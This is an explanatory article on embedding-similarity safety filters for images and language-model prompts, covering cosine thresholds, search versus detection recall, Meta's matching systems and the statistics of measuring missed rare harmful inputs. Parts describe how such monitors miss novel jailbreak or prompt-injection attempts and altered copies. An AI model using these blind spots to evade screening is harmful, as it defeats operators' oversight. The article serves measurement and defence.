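# Embedding-similarity safety filters and their recall on rare harmful inputs

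## What is an embedding-similarity safety filter?

An embedding-similarity safety filter is a program that screens images, videos or text by comparing each new item with a stored collection of items that people have judged harmful. A neural network called an encoder first turns each item into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the filter compares these embeddings rather than raw pixels or words. Developers train the encoder so that similar items get nearby embeddings. If a new item's embedding is close enough to a stored one, the filter flags the item, and the operator can then remove it, label it or send it to a reviewer.

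Social media companies have used such filters for years to find copies of banned images. Software vendors now offer them to block unwanted prompts to language models, and the image generator Stable Diffusion comes with one that checks its output.

The stored embeddings form the reference set, and a filter can catch only inputs that resemble something in it. It may therefore miss tail inputs, which are harmful inputs of a rare kind, with few or no examples in the reference set or the encoder's training data. Large systems can miss more of these because they search only part of the reference set to save time and store the embeddings with fewer bits to save memory.

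### From an item to a score

Much of the vocabulary comes from general vector search. *The Faiss Library* (Douze, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's software for searching large collections of embeddings. Under what the paper calls the "embedding contract", the encoder's developers must make distances between embeddings fit the task, and the search software must find the nearest embeddings as accurately as it can. In a safety filter, a failure on either side lets a harmful item through, but the two failures need quite different repairs.

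The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For two vectors $a$ and $b$,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching coordinates, and the bottom is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The reference entry with the highest cosine similarity to an input is its nearest neighbour, and the $k$ entries with the highest similarities are its $k$ nearest neighbours.

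Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of input $x$, $r_1,\ldots,r_N$ for the reference entries and $\tau$ for the similarity threshold. The basic decision rule is:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } \max_i \cos(f(x),r_i)\ge\tau.$$

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but three are enough to show the rule at work. Suppose the reference set holds $r_1=(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)$ and $r_2=(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$, from two adverts for illegal firearms, and $r_3=(0,\,0,\,1)$, from the only stored recruitment poster of an obscure violent group. All three have length 1. Now three inputs arrive:

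- A, a new firearms advert, with embedding (8, 4, 1) and length 9
- B, a different poster for the same violent group, with embedding (2, 3, 6) and length 7
- C, a harmless concert poster in a similar style, with embedding (1, 4, 8) and length 9

For A and $r_1$ the sum of products is 8 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0 = 8.8, and dividing by 9 gives 0.98. The other scores follow in the same way.

| Input | Similarity to r₁ | Similarity to r₂ | Similarity to r₃ | Flagged at τ = 0.9? |
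|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmful) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.11 | Yes |
| B (harmful) | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.86 | No |
| C (harmless) | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.89 | No |

The filter catches A and misses B. Lowering τ to 0.85 would catch B, but C scores higher than B, so any threshold low enough to flag B also flags C. Storing B as a fourth entry would catch later copies of B, but it would also flag C, which has a cosine similarity of 0.98 to B. The operator needs an encoder that places B and C further apart, or a second check after the match.

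One variant replaces the last step of the rule with a majority vote. The reference set also holds harmless examples, and the filter flags an input if most of its $k$ nearest entries are harmful. A kind of harm with a single stored example can then supply only one vote. With $k=5$, the filter would flag an input of that kind only if at least two harmful entries of other kinds were among its five nearest.

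Another variant compares the input with the average embedding of each class, which takes little compute because there is only one comparison per class. It can give rare kinds of harmful input low scores. The average of the three entries above points mostly towards firearms, so an exact copy of $r_3$ would score only 0.45 against it.

Range search, the third common variant, returns every entry within a set distance of the input. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals $2-2\cos(a,b)$, so a cosine threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a radius of about 0.447. A filter that flags an input whenever range search finds a match makes the same decisions as the basic rule, but it also gives the operator the full list of matches to weigh in a later step.

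### Detection recall and search recall

Detection recall is the share of harmful inputs that the filter flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. In the example, detection recall is 0.5 and the false-positive rate is 0 at τ = 0.9, while both are 1 at τ = 0.85.

Engineers who build search software report a different recall. Exact search compares an input with every entry in the reference set, which is too slow when the set is large. Approximate search examines only some entries, selected using an index, a data structure built in advance. Search recall is the share of an input's true nearest neighbours that the approximate search returns, whether or not the input is harmful. Douze and colleagues measure it against the results of exact search. For range search, if $R$ is the set of entries truly within the radius and $\hat R$ is the set returned by the approximate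 search, search recall is $|R\cap\hat R|/|R|$.

Input B shows how much the two numbers can differ. A perfect search returns its true nearest neighbour, $r_3$, so search recall is 100%. The filter still misses B because the similarity between B and $r_3$ is 0.86, below the 0.9 threshold, and no improvement to the index can change that.

The filter can also catch an input on which search recall is zero. Suppose the index skips $r_1$ when A arrives. The search returns $r_2$ instead of the nearest neighbour, so its recall on this input is zero. A's best remaining score is 0.89, so the filter now misses A at τ = 0.9 but still flags it at τ = 0.85. The index has a second entry for firearms adverts but only one for the violent group's posters. If it skips $r_3$, B's best score drops to 0.51, and B gets through at any threshold an operator would be likely to choose. A high average search recall can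 therefore hide a much larger loss on the kinds of harm with the fewest stored examples.

Douze and colleagues state that search accuracy is an intermediate goal. The accuracy of the whole application also depends on how well the distance measure tracks what counts as a match. Their benchmarks measure search over general image and text embeddings, so a 99% result on one of them applies only to the search stage of a safety filter.

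### One image through Meta's pipeline

Content moderation is a major application of Faiss, and Douze and colleagues outline how Meta does it. First, human reviewers label images and videos that break a policy. An encoder such as SSCD (a network for detecting copied images) then embeds them, and a Faiss index stores the embeddings.

When a user posts a screenshot of one of the labelled images, the system embeds the screenshot and searches the index for similar examples, typically with a range query. It aggregates the matches and passes the result to another classifier or a human reviewer. These later stages can reject false matches, but they cannot catch a harmful image if the search found no matches for it, unless another system flags it.

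Meta's *Using AI to detect COVID-19 misinformation and exploitative content* (2020) describes a production system of this type, SimSearchNet. Meta built it to find near-exact duplicates of images, using a convolutional neural network, a common design for image recognition. Once independent fact-checkers had found an image false or misleading, SimSearchNet looked for near-duplicates among new uploads so that Meta could put warning labels on them. It checked every image uploaded to Facebook and Instagram, billions a day, against human-curated databases for particular tasks.

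In April 2020, Meta labelled about 50 million pieces of COVID-19 content based on about 7,500 fact-checking articles, or nearly 6,700 labels per article. SimSearchNet may not have produced all of those labels. The ratio shows why matching is appealing, because fact-checkers could spend their time on new claims instead of copies, but it doesn't measure how many copies were missed.

The engineers also showed the opposite danger, with examples such as an image almost identical to a piece of misinformation, except that its banner makes no false claim. This image is a real example of input C, and it gives the operator a reason to set a high threshold.

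By November 2020 Meta had a successor, SimSearchNet++. According to Meta's *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020), it handled a wider range of alterations, including crops, blurs and screenshots. Meta trained it to match variations of an image using self-supervised learning, which needs no human labels. For images that contain text, the system also read the words by optical character recognition and used them to verify the match. A check like this could tell the two banners apart. Meta reported better recall at "extremely high precision" (precision is the share of flags that are correct), but it published no figure for either, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

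The same post also describes a looser kind of matching, for posts that make the same claim with different words or pictures, such as "masks are dangerous" and "face coverings are not safe." To find these, Meta used LASER, an encoder that places sentences from many languages in one shared space, and ObjectDNA, which looks for key objects in an image and ignores the background. Near-duplicates could get a warning label immediately, while looser matches went to fact-checkers. Human review makes sense for the looser matches because a wider radius brings in more of both B and C, which someone then has to sort.

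### What Meta still runs

The names SimSearchNet and SimSearchNet++ date from 2020. Meta's recent regulatory filings don't name a model, but they show that the company still uses matching. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists matching as one of three primary detection technologies, alongside artificial intelligence and limits on how fast accounts can act. It looks for identical or near-identical copies of web links, text, images, audio and video that Meta has already found in violation, and the company typically removes what matches. Meta writes in its *Report March 2026* (2026), a filing on disinformation in the European Union, that it identifies identical and near-identical versions of fact-checked content across Facebook and Instagram, and rejects adverts that match.

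Neither description specifies embeddings, and finding an identical file does not require them. Near-duplicate matching certainly continues, but it is only a reasonable guess that it uses a descendant of SimSearchNet. Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* describes a narrower system that does use embeddings. The company makes them from photographs of public figures and compares them with images in suspected scam adverts. After a match, Meta checks whether the advert is misusing the person's image.

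Filters that match only near-identical content may miss very similar videos. In June 2025, a Facebook page posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings, supposedly in the Israeli city of Haifa, which drew more than 700,000 views. The news agency AFP had already identified a very similar video as fake. In *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, said the post may have gone unrated because Meta passes ratings on only to identical and near-identical content, and a line of text over the picture had perhaps prevented a match. The Board wanted ratings to reach a broader class of very similar videos. It did not confirm the cause or give a similarity score.

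The stages before and after matching have changed more. Meta announced in January 2025 that it was ending its fact-checking programme in the United States, which removes one source of new reference entries. Human review, the last stage of the pipeline, is also shrinking. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would move content enforcement to more advanced AI systems over the next few years, and *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that the new tools are built on large language models. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that by June AI was doing half of the company's content review.

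Meta and some of its employees disagree about how well this works. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees complained to the *Guardian* that the AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts they should leave up. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Both the complaint and the reply concern how the systems judge content, and neither covers how often the matching step finds a copy.

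### Filters for prompts

The same rule works on text that users send to a language model. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* is a typical example, part of the gateway software that passes requests from an application to a model. The operator writes a list of denied phrases. When a prompt arrives, the guard gets the prompt's embedding from an outside provider (OpenAI, Mistral or Microsoft's Azure), computes its cosine similarity to every phrase on the list, and blocks the prompt if any score reaches a threshold, 0.65 by default. This is exact search, with no approximate index that could miss a match, so all the guard's misses come from the encoder, the list or the threshold.

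The guard can instead use a list of allowed phrases and block any prompt that resembles none of them. In WSO2's example, a coding assistant allows four phrases, including "write code" and "debug this function", with a similarity threshold of 0.60. This approach is likely to block unusual harmful prompts, but also unusual harmless ones.

The default similarity threshold is 0.65 for every embedding provider, but encoders distribute their scores differently, so 0.65 may not mean the same degree of similarity in each. WSO2 advises operators to start there and adjust the threshold based on what they observe. If the operator does not specify which part of a request holds the prompt, the guard embeds the entire request as one string, so the score reflects the whole request rather than just the user's prompt. The product documentation gives no detection recall or false-positive rate.

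In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) describe a "vector defence" against prompts that try to override a model's instructions or persuade it to break its safety rules. The operator collects known attack prompts from public repositories, research datasets and exercises in which testers deliberately attack the model, then embeds them with one encoder and stores them with threat labels. The same encoder embeds each incoming prompt, and the filter flags the prompt if its similarity to the stored prompts scores above a threshold. They judge that the design works well on paraphrases of known attacks but poorly on new attacks that fall in a different region of the embedding space.

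### Why operators choose similarity

The first advantage of these filters is that they can be updated quickly. When a new kind of harmful image starts to circulate, the operator can embed one example and add it to the reference set in seconds. A classifier-based monitor, a model trained on labelled examples to output a harm score, usually needs more examples and another round of training. Douze and colleagues note more generally that a nearest-neighbour classifier takes less work to update with new samples than a neural network. Some types of index accept new vectors immediately, but others need rebuilding, so updating a very large system may take longer.

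An operator can add an entry in seconds, but the entry covers only copies and close variants of one item. In the worked example, the filter already held one poster from the violent group and still let the second one through.

The other advantage is that operators can trace every flag to the entry that caused it, which they can't do with a classifier's harm score. WSO2's guard can return the matched phrase and its score with the refusal, which helps the operator decide whether to change the phrase or the threshold.

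On a large platform, knowing which stored entry a post matched matters most when that entry was added by mistake. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) concerned a drawing of police violence that Meta had wrongly removed from Facebook. Meta keeps "banks" of violating images and can automatically remove whatever matches them, and the Board warned that the banks amplify the effect of adding an image by mistake. One bad entry takes down every harmless post that matches it, whether the bank compares embeddings or simpler fingerprints. The Board asked Meta to reassess entries whose removals users often appeal successfully, and to publish the rate at which harmless content ends up in the banks.

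Meta's 2025 report to European regulators describes a similar procedure. Meta tracks how often its automated tools act, how often users appeal and how often the appeals succeed, and it re-reviews any entry in its list of known violations that shows abnormal signals. Before it launches a new matching technology, it logs what the technology would have done and has people check the results.

These repairs work for wrongful removals because users whose posts disappear have a reason to complain. A harmful post that matched nothing produces no appeal and leaves no matched entry to re-examine. The indicator of accuracy in Meta's 2025 report, the overturn rate, has the same gap. It is the share of automated actions that the company later reversed. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025, and ranged from 5.9% to 24.7% for unpaid Facebook content, depending on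 the EU language. It pools matching with the other technologies and excludes any input that all of them missed.

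## Why is recall on rare harmful inputs hard to measure?

Recall, unlike an overturn rate, depends on the harmful items that a filter missed, and nobody has a list of those. Someone has to look for them among the unflagged inputs, almost all of which are harmless.

Recall on rare harmful inputs is hard to measure partly because "rare" has three meanings. First, harmful inputs can be a small share of all traffic. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. Second, one kind of harm can be a small share of the harmful inputs, such as posters for an obscure violent group. Third, an input can be unusual for the encoder or the index because its embedding lies far from those of the items used to train the encoder or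 build the index.

A harmful input can be rare because few people post it or because it is unusual for the encoder or index, and the two don't always go together. An exact copy of a stored image is easy to catch even if only one person a year posts it, while a new slang term for a drug may appear in thousands of posts a day and still be unusual for the encoder. Measuring recall takes a lot of work when the base rate is low. Rare kinds of harm also barely affect average recall, so a filter can fail on them without anyone noticing. It is most likely to fail on inputs that are unusual for the encoder or index.

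### Base rates and false positives

Suppose a filter screens 10 million inputs, of which 100 are harmful. If its recall is 60% and its false-positive rate is 1%, it flags 60 harmful inputs and about 100,000 harmless ones. Reviewers would then open nearly 1,700 flagged items for each harmful one they found.

The table holds recall at 60% while the false-positive rate falls. In practice, an operator who raised τ to get fewer false positives would also lose some recall.

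| False-positive rate | Harmless inputs flagged | Harmful inputs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 60 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 60 | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 60 | 5.7% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 60 | 37.5% |

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made the same argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer systems. Axelsson assumed that 2 in 100,000 log records came from an intrusion. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to about 58%, so the share depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. The scenario was hypothetical, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector, including one used for content moderation.

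Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is useless at such base rates. In the example above, a filter that flagged nothing would be 99.999% accurate, while the filter that catches 60 harmful inputs would be 99% accurate. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million news-site comments, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but found 33% of the toxic comments.

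A test set made up mostly of harmful cases can also make accuracy look high despite many false positives. *Jev-Guard* (2026) reports 85% accuracy in content safety and a 54% false-positive rate for a model that checks the actions of AI agents. Both figures are possible only because about three quarters of the test cases were harmful. On ordinary traffic, where nearly all inputs are harmless, the same error rates would give an accuracy of about 46%.

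Researchers fix a low false-positive rate and report recall at that rate. They raise the filter's threshold until it flags, say, 1% of a set of harmless inputs, then measure the share of harmful inputs that still score above it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. Harmless inputs are plentiful, so the false-positive rate is easy to measure. It also comes with firmer guarantees than recall. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a calibration method tested on email phishing, controls how many legitimate messages end up in each action tier but does not guarantee recall.

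A stated false-alarm rate of 1% applies only to the harmless inputs on which it is measured. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compares monitors that read a language model's internal activity with the model's own refusals. The monitors had no advantage at a matched false-alarm rate. When the threshold was instead set on plainly worded harmless prompts and the test used reworded ones, one monitor flagged 72% to 79% of the harmful prompts that the model had answered. Presumably the rewording also raised the scores of harmless prompts, which would put the real false-alarm rate above 1%.

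Measured recall also depends on what counts as a flag. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited their own filter, CASCADE, which combines rules with embedding similarity to 565 reference texts. In one configuration, it could allow an input, block it or refer it to a person. If referrals count as flags, recall was 94.8% and the false-positive rate was 11.7%. If only blocks count, the same run had a recall of 0.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.5%. Readers can't tell from either pair of figures that the filter referred 68.5% of all inputs to a person.

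### Three ways to miss a harmful input

Detection recall is easier to diagnose as a product of three factors. Let $E$ be the event that at least one reference entry lies within the similarity threshold of a harmful input, $S$ the event that the search finds such an entry, and $C$ the event that the entry's score still passes after compression. Then

$$\text{detection recall}\approx P(E)\times P(S\mid E)\times P(C\mid E,S).$$

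The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor applies only to inputs that got through the previous step. The equation is approximate because it leaves out inputs that are flagged only because compression pushes their score over the threshold.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how an average can mislead.

| | Common kinds | Rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| An entry lies within the threshold | 0.95 | 0.30 |
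| The search finds it | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| The compressed score still passes | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Detection recall | 93% | 23% |

If rare kinds make up 5% of the harmful inputs, and recall is 93.1% on common kinds and 23.0% on rare ones, overall recall is 0.95 × 0.931 + 0.05 × 0.230, or about 90%. Yet the filter misses more than three quarters of the rare inputs, and those misses are 37% of its total. If recall on rare kinds fell to zero, overall recall would drop by only about one percentage point, which an operator could easily mistake for noise.

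Of every 100 rare harmful inputs, 70 have no reference entry within the threshold. Search errors cause another 4 or 5 misses, and compression causes 2 or 3. A perfect index with no compression would therefore raise recall on rare kinds only from 23% to 30%. Raising it further would require more reference entries, a better encoder or a lower threshold.

Published tests of other detectors show gaps in detection rates between categories. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) tested specialised products that screen prompts to language models. Detection fell to 0% for some products on critical categories such as malware and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, even when the prompts were openly harmful. The test compared whole products, so it doesn't show how much recall a similarity filter would lose on those categories.

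### How many harmful inputs does a test need?

Suppose a filter catches all $n$ harmful inputs in a test. If its true miss rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no misses would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

To show a miss rate below 1%, an operator needs to test the filter on about 300 harmful inputs with no misses. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, finding that many would take a random sample of about 30 million inputs. If the rare kinds make up 5% of harmful inputs, showing the same for them alone would take a sample of about 600 million.

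Smaller samples give very imprecise estimates of recall. The 100 harmful inputs in the running example would include about five of rare kinds. If the filter caught one of the five, the 95% confidence interval for its recall on rare kinds would run from 0.5% to 72%.

The formula also assumes that the test inputs are independent. CASCADE's test set had 5,000 records, but Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found that many repeated the same texts, either as copies or inside templates. The set contained at most 1,286 independent groups, so using 5,000 in the formula would give a bound that is far too tight.

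Filters miss some harmful inputs, and the operator has to estimate how many. Wei and colleagues describe the usual method. Reviewers label a random sample of flagged items to estimate how many flags were correct, then a random sample of unflagged items to estimate how many harmful ones were missed. Recall is the number of correct flags divided by the number of correct flags plus missed harmful items.

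Labelling the unflagged items takes the most work. To estimate the harmful share within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence, reviewers need about 9,500 labels if 1% of the items are harmful and 96,000 if 0.1% are. In the running example, 40 harmful inputs remain among 9.9 million unflagged ones, and the same calculation gives 24 million labels, more than twice the number of unflagged inputs. With the standard correction for a finite population, reviewers would still have to label about 7 million.

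Real platforms have the same problem. In *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, which describes how YouTube samples videos, Liu (2019) says that estimating prevalence with an error of no more than 20% requires a sample with roughly 100 violating videos. For the rarer policies, most uniform samples contained none.

### Sampling where harm is likelier

The obvious remedy is to label more of the inputs that look suspicious and correct for having done so. In stratified sampling, the operator sorts unflagged inputs into bins by a classifier's harm score and labels a random sample from each. The estimate weights each bin by its size:

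$$\hat p=\sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h,$$

where $N_h$ is the number of inputs in bin $h$, $N$ is the total and $\hat p_h$ is the harmful share of that bin's sample. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient, but it doesn't bias the estimate, because people supply the labels and every bin gets a random sample.

Wei and colleagues tried this on personal attacks in six Reddit forums and calculated that it needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling. They estimated that moderation had removed about 10% of the personal attacks in r/politics and 84% in r/legaladvice. Both estimates are upper limits because they assume that every removed comment was a personal attack. They also cover human and automated moderation together. Between 1.5% and 7% of the remaining comments were attacks, a far higher rate than in the running example.

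Importance sampling gives each input its own chance of selection. An input that is 50 times as likely to be selected as under uniform sampling counts for 1/50 as much in the estimate. Liu derives that the chance of selection should be proportional to the square root of the probability that an item is harmful. If one video is 100 times as likely as another to violate a policy, reviewers should be only ten times as likely to sample it.

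Pinterest has used importance sampling in daily production for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which samples posts weighted by their number of views multiplied by a risk score. Across three policy areas, its samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone. However, relying too much on the score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, weighting by the fourth power of the score gave a confidence interval 2.9 times as wide as weighting by the score itself.

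Methods that use a score to choose which inputs to review are weakest on tail inputs, the harmful inputs that the score ranks low, because reviewers seldom see them. The estimate is still right on average across samples, but a single sample will usually contain no tail inputs, and the reported uncertainty will then be too small. In Liu's toy example, 10,000 labels include on average about 6.7 violations from the low-risk group. About a third of the time they include five or fewer, and the calculated error is then at least 9% too small.

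Liu addresses this by drawing between a tenth and a half of the sample at random, regardless of score. This prevents any single item from getting an enormous weight, but it doesn't ensure that the sample contains enough tail inputs. Suppose an operator labels 10,000 of the 9.9 million unflagged inputs, with 2,000 of them chosen at random. If the filter has missed four tail inputs, the chance that the random part includes any of them is less than 1 in 1,000.

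Every input the filter missed has a similarity below the threshold τ, so the filter's own score is a poor guide to its misses. A classifier trained on other data is a better guide, provided it doesn't miss the same inputs.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much bias targeted sampling can cause. In simulations by Dobi and colleagues, a deteriorating risk score widened the confidence interval by up to 63% but left the bias below 0.3%. In simulations by Leipus (2026), reported in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, targeting could cause considerable bias when the classifier's error rates or thresholds were poorly matched to the true prevalence. The results probably differ because Leipus also simulated errors by the human moderators. Weighting corrects for unequal chances of selection if the operator knows those chances and none is zero, but it can't correct for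 wrong labels.

### When the labeller makes mistakes

Language models have made labelling much cheaper. Pinterest's system processes more than a million items a day, a pace at which 30 million would take about a month. But at low base rates the labeller has the same trouble with false positives as the filter. Dobi and colleagues write the measured share of harmful items as

$$\theta_L=r\theta+f(1-\theta),$$

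where $\theta$ is the true share, $r$ the labeller's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate. If both $\theta$ and $f$ are 0.1%, about half of the items that the labeller marks as harmful are mistakes.

The problem is much worse in the running example. A labeller with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mistake about 9,900 harmless inputs for misses, on top of the 40 real ones, and the filter's estimated recall would drop from 60% to less than 1%. Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives a correction, $\theta=(\theta_L-f)/(r-f)$, but the operator would have to know $f$ extremely precisely, because an error of one in a million in $f$ would change the estimated number of misses by ten.

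People can check everything the model marks as harmful, but this would take a lot of work because a sample of 30 million would produce about 30,000 false alarms at this error rate. Harmful inputs the model misses would still go uncounted, and unusual inputs are likely to be overrepresented among them.

*Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) describes a method that needs even fewer labels. The operator calibrates a score once against labelled samples, then estimates the prevalence in each later experiment from view logs alone. This suits frequent comparisons between product versions, but it is a poor way to find rare harmful inputs, because a new kind of harm that scores low would barely change the estimate until someone labelled a fresh sample.

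User reports are a poor substitute for sampling. Dobi and colleagues found that the prevalence of harmful content correlated only weakly with confirmed reports, and they note that some users don't report such content because they were looking for it.

### Planted test items

An operator can avoid the low base rate by feeding known harmful items to the filter and counting how many it flags. Three hundred items are then easy to obtain, even of a rare kind. But this measures recall on the planted items, which may be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

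In the CASCADE audit, the filter flagged 86% of the original harmful texts, 97% of those that the developers had put inside templates, and 99.9% of a group labelled "synthetic", almost all of which were also texts inside a template. The templates for harmful texts contained telltale phrases such as "hidden instruction". A rule that matched only those templates, regardless of the text inside, would have caught 73% of the harmful records with no false positives.

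Test items may already be in the reference set. Nearly three quarters of CASCADE's distinct reference texts appeared word for word in the test data. Among original harmful texts, recall was 92% on those that were also in the reference set and 83% on the rest. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş removed all the shared records, overall recall hardly changed, because those records were mostly of the hardest type. The effect of the overlap became visible only when they compared texts of the same type. CASCADE also uses rules, so the nine-point gap doesn't isolate how much its similarity stage gains from having a text in the reference set.

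Operators can also plant deliberately difficult items. OpenAI selects test conversations that are likely to go wrong and warns that the resulting error rates don't represent average traffic. Such tests can compare two versions of a system, but their results come from a different population than the live false-positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on classifiers that guard a language model, reports refusal rates from the first week of live traffic and robustness from tests by people trying to break the system. Neither figure measures recall on harmful prompts that ordinary users send.

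For a similarity filter, the most informative planted items are probably new examples of rare kinds of harmful input, created by people who haven't seen the reference set. Evaluators should then report recall separately for each kind, along with the number of independent examples.

### Exact search beside the live index

Losses in the search itself are much easier to measure because nobody has to judge whether an input is harmful. The operator runs exact search on a sample of inputs and compares the results with those from the live index. *Continuous recall measurement* (Gallant, 2024) describes how the search company turbopuffer does this for 1% of its customers' queries. Gallant estimates that searching 10 million vectors exhaustively takes about 20 seconds, compared with 0.35 seconds with an index, so checking every query would be too slow.

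The company aims for an average recall@10, the share of the ten nearest neighbours that the index returns, of 90% to 95%. This figure is for general vector search. In a filter, a high average can hide the loss of the only entry that would have flagged a rare input. Robustness-δ@K, which counts the queries whose recall reaches a set level δ, is better in that respect.

Smaller checks are common and much weaker. The recall test in turbopuffer's documentation runs 25 searches by default, using vectors from the index as queries unless the user supplies their own. These queries resemble the stored data, so the test omits the unusual inputs that an index is most likely to get wrong. Qdrant's *Measuring ANN Recall* recommends a representative sample of the user's own queries, typically 20 to 50. If 25 searches all find the nearest neighbour, the index could still fail on up to 11% of searches at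 95% confidence. With 50 searches, the limit is about 6%.

Even a 1% sample of live traffic is too small to reliably include rare harmful inputs. In the running example, it would contain 100,000 of the 10 million inputs, with one harmful input on average and about a 5% chance of including any of the five rare ones. An operator should therefore add planted items of rare kinds and harmful inputs reported by users or other systems, then check whether exact and approximate search lead to the same decision at τ. If the exact search uses uncompressed embeddings, the comparison also covers losses from compression. It can't detect harmful inputs that the filter misses because no entry is within the threshold, as happened with 70% of the rare ones in the worked example.

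## How much harmful content do these filters recognise?

If a filter uses exact search and stores its embeddings uncompressed, every miss comes from the encoder, the reference set or the threshold. Measured recall varies widely. At a strict false-positive rate, the best openly available encoder detects about three quarters of altered copies of known images. On new harmful prompts, one filter's recall ranged from 92% to 3%, depending mostly on how closely the prompts resembled the stored ones.

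### Caps on a sphere

Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so a filter can scale every embedding to length 1 without changing any score. The embeddings then lie on the surface of a sphere, and the points that match a given reference entry form a round cap centred on it. The cap extends $\arccos\tau$ from its centre, which is 26 degrees at τ = 0.9 and 49 degrees at τ = 0.66. The filter flags whatever falls in the union of the caps:

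$$F_\tau=\bigcup_{i=1}^{N}\{u:\ \|u\|=1,\ u\cdot r_i\ge\tau\}.$$

The filter misses any harmful input that falls outside every cap, meaning that its similarity to each stored entry is below the threshold τ. The operator can add caps by storing more entries, widen them by lowering τ, or change the encoder, which changes the position of every embedding on the sphere.

Widening the cap is the easiest option, but the cap grows in every direction, not just towards harmful content. In the worked example from the first section, the violent group's other poster is 31 degrees from its stored poster, while the harmless concert poster is 27 degrees away. A cap wide enough to catch the group's other poster would also flag the concert poster.

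Harmless text is often closer to a stored harmful example than new harmful text is, because embeddings reflect subject and style. A warning about a scam, for example, uses much of the scam's vocabulary, so it may well be closer to a stored scam than a new scam with a different story is.

Caps also grow faster in more dimensions. Widening a cap from 26 to 49 degrees makes it 3.4 times as large with three coordinates and about 170 times as large with ten. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but they aren't spread evenly over the sphere, so the number of extra false positives has to be measured.

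### Altered copies of known images

*The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) lists five levels of similarity between two images: identical files, near-exact duplicates, edited copies of one source image, different pictures of the same object, and pictures of the same category of object. Copy detection covers the first three. A new photograph of a known weapon is not a copy, so a good copy detector should not report a match.

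The evidence on copies comes from ordinary photographs, so it applies to safety filters only if people edit harmful images in similar ways.

SSCD, the encoder mentioned earlier in connection with Meta's pipeline, is a good example of how developers build such a detector. Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022), trained it without human labels. They made two altered versions of each image in a batch, using blur, rotation, added text, emoji and pieces of other images. For two versions $i$ and $j$ of the same image, with embeddings $z_i$ and $z_j$, the basic training loss is

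$$\ell_{ij}=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(z_i,z_j)/T)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(\cos(z_i,z_k)/T)}.$$

The loss falls when the two versions move closer together or the other images in the batch move away. The constant $T$, set to 0.05, controls how much the closest competitors matter. A second term pushes each embedding away from its nearest neighbour among the other images:

$$L_{\text{spread}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\min_{j}\|z_i-z_j\|.$$

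$N$ is the number of embeddings in the batch, and $j$ runs over versions of other images. The logarithm makes the push strong for very close pairs and weak for distant ones, so the embeddings spread fairly evenly over the sphere. One threshold can then work about equally well everywhere.

Pizzi and colleagues measured micro average precision, which ranks all proposed matches for all inputs in a single list and scores the list from 0 to 100. Adding the second term raised the score from 33.0 to 50.4. Using more varied alterations and training images closer to the test data raised it to 61.5.

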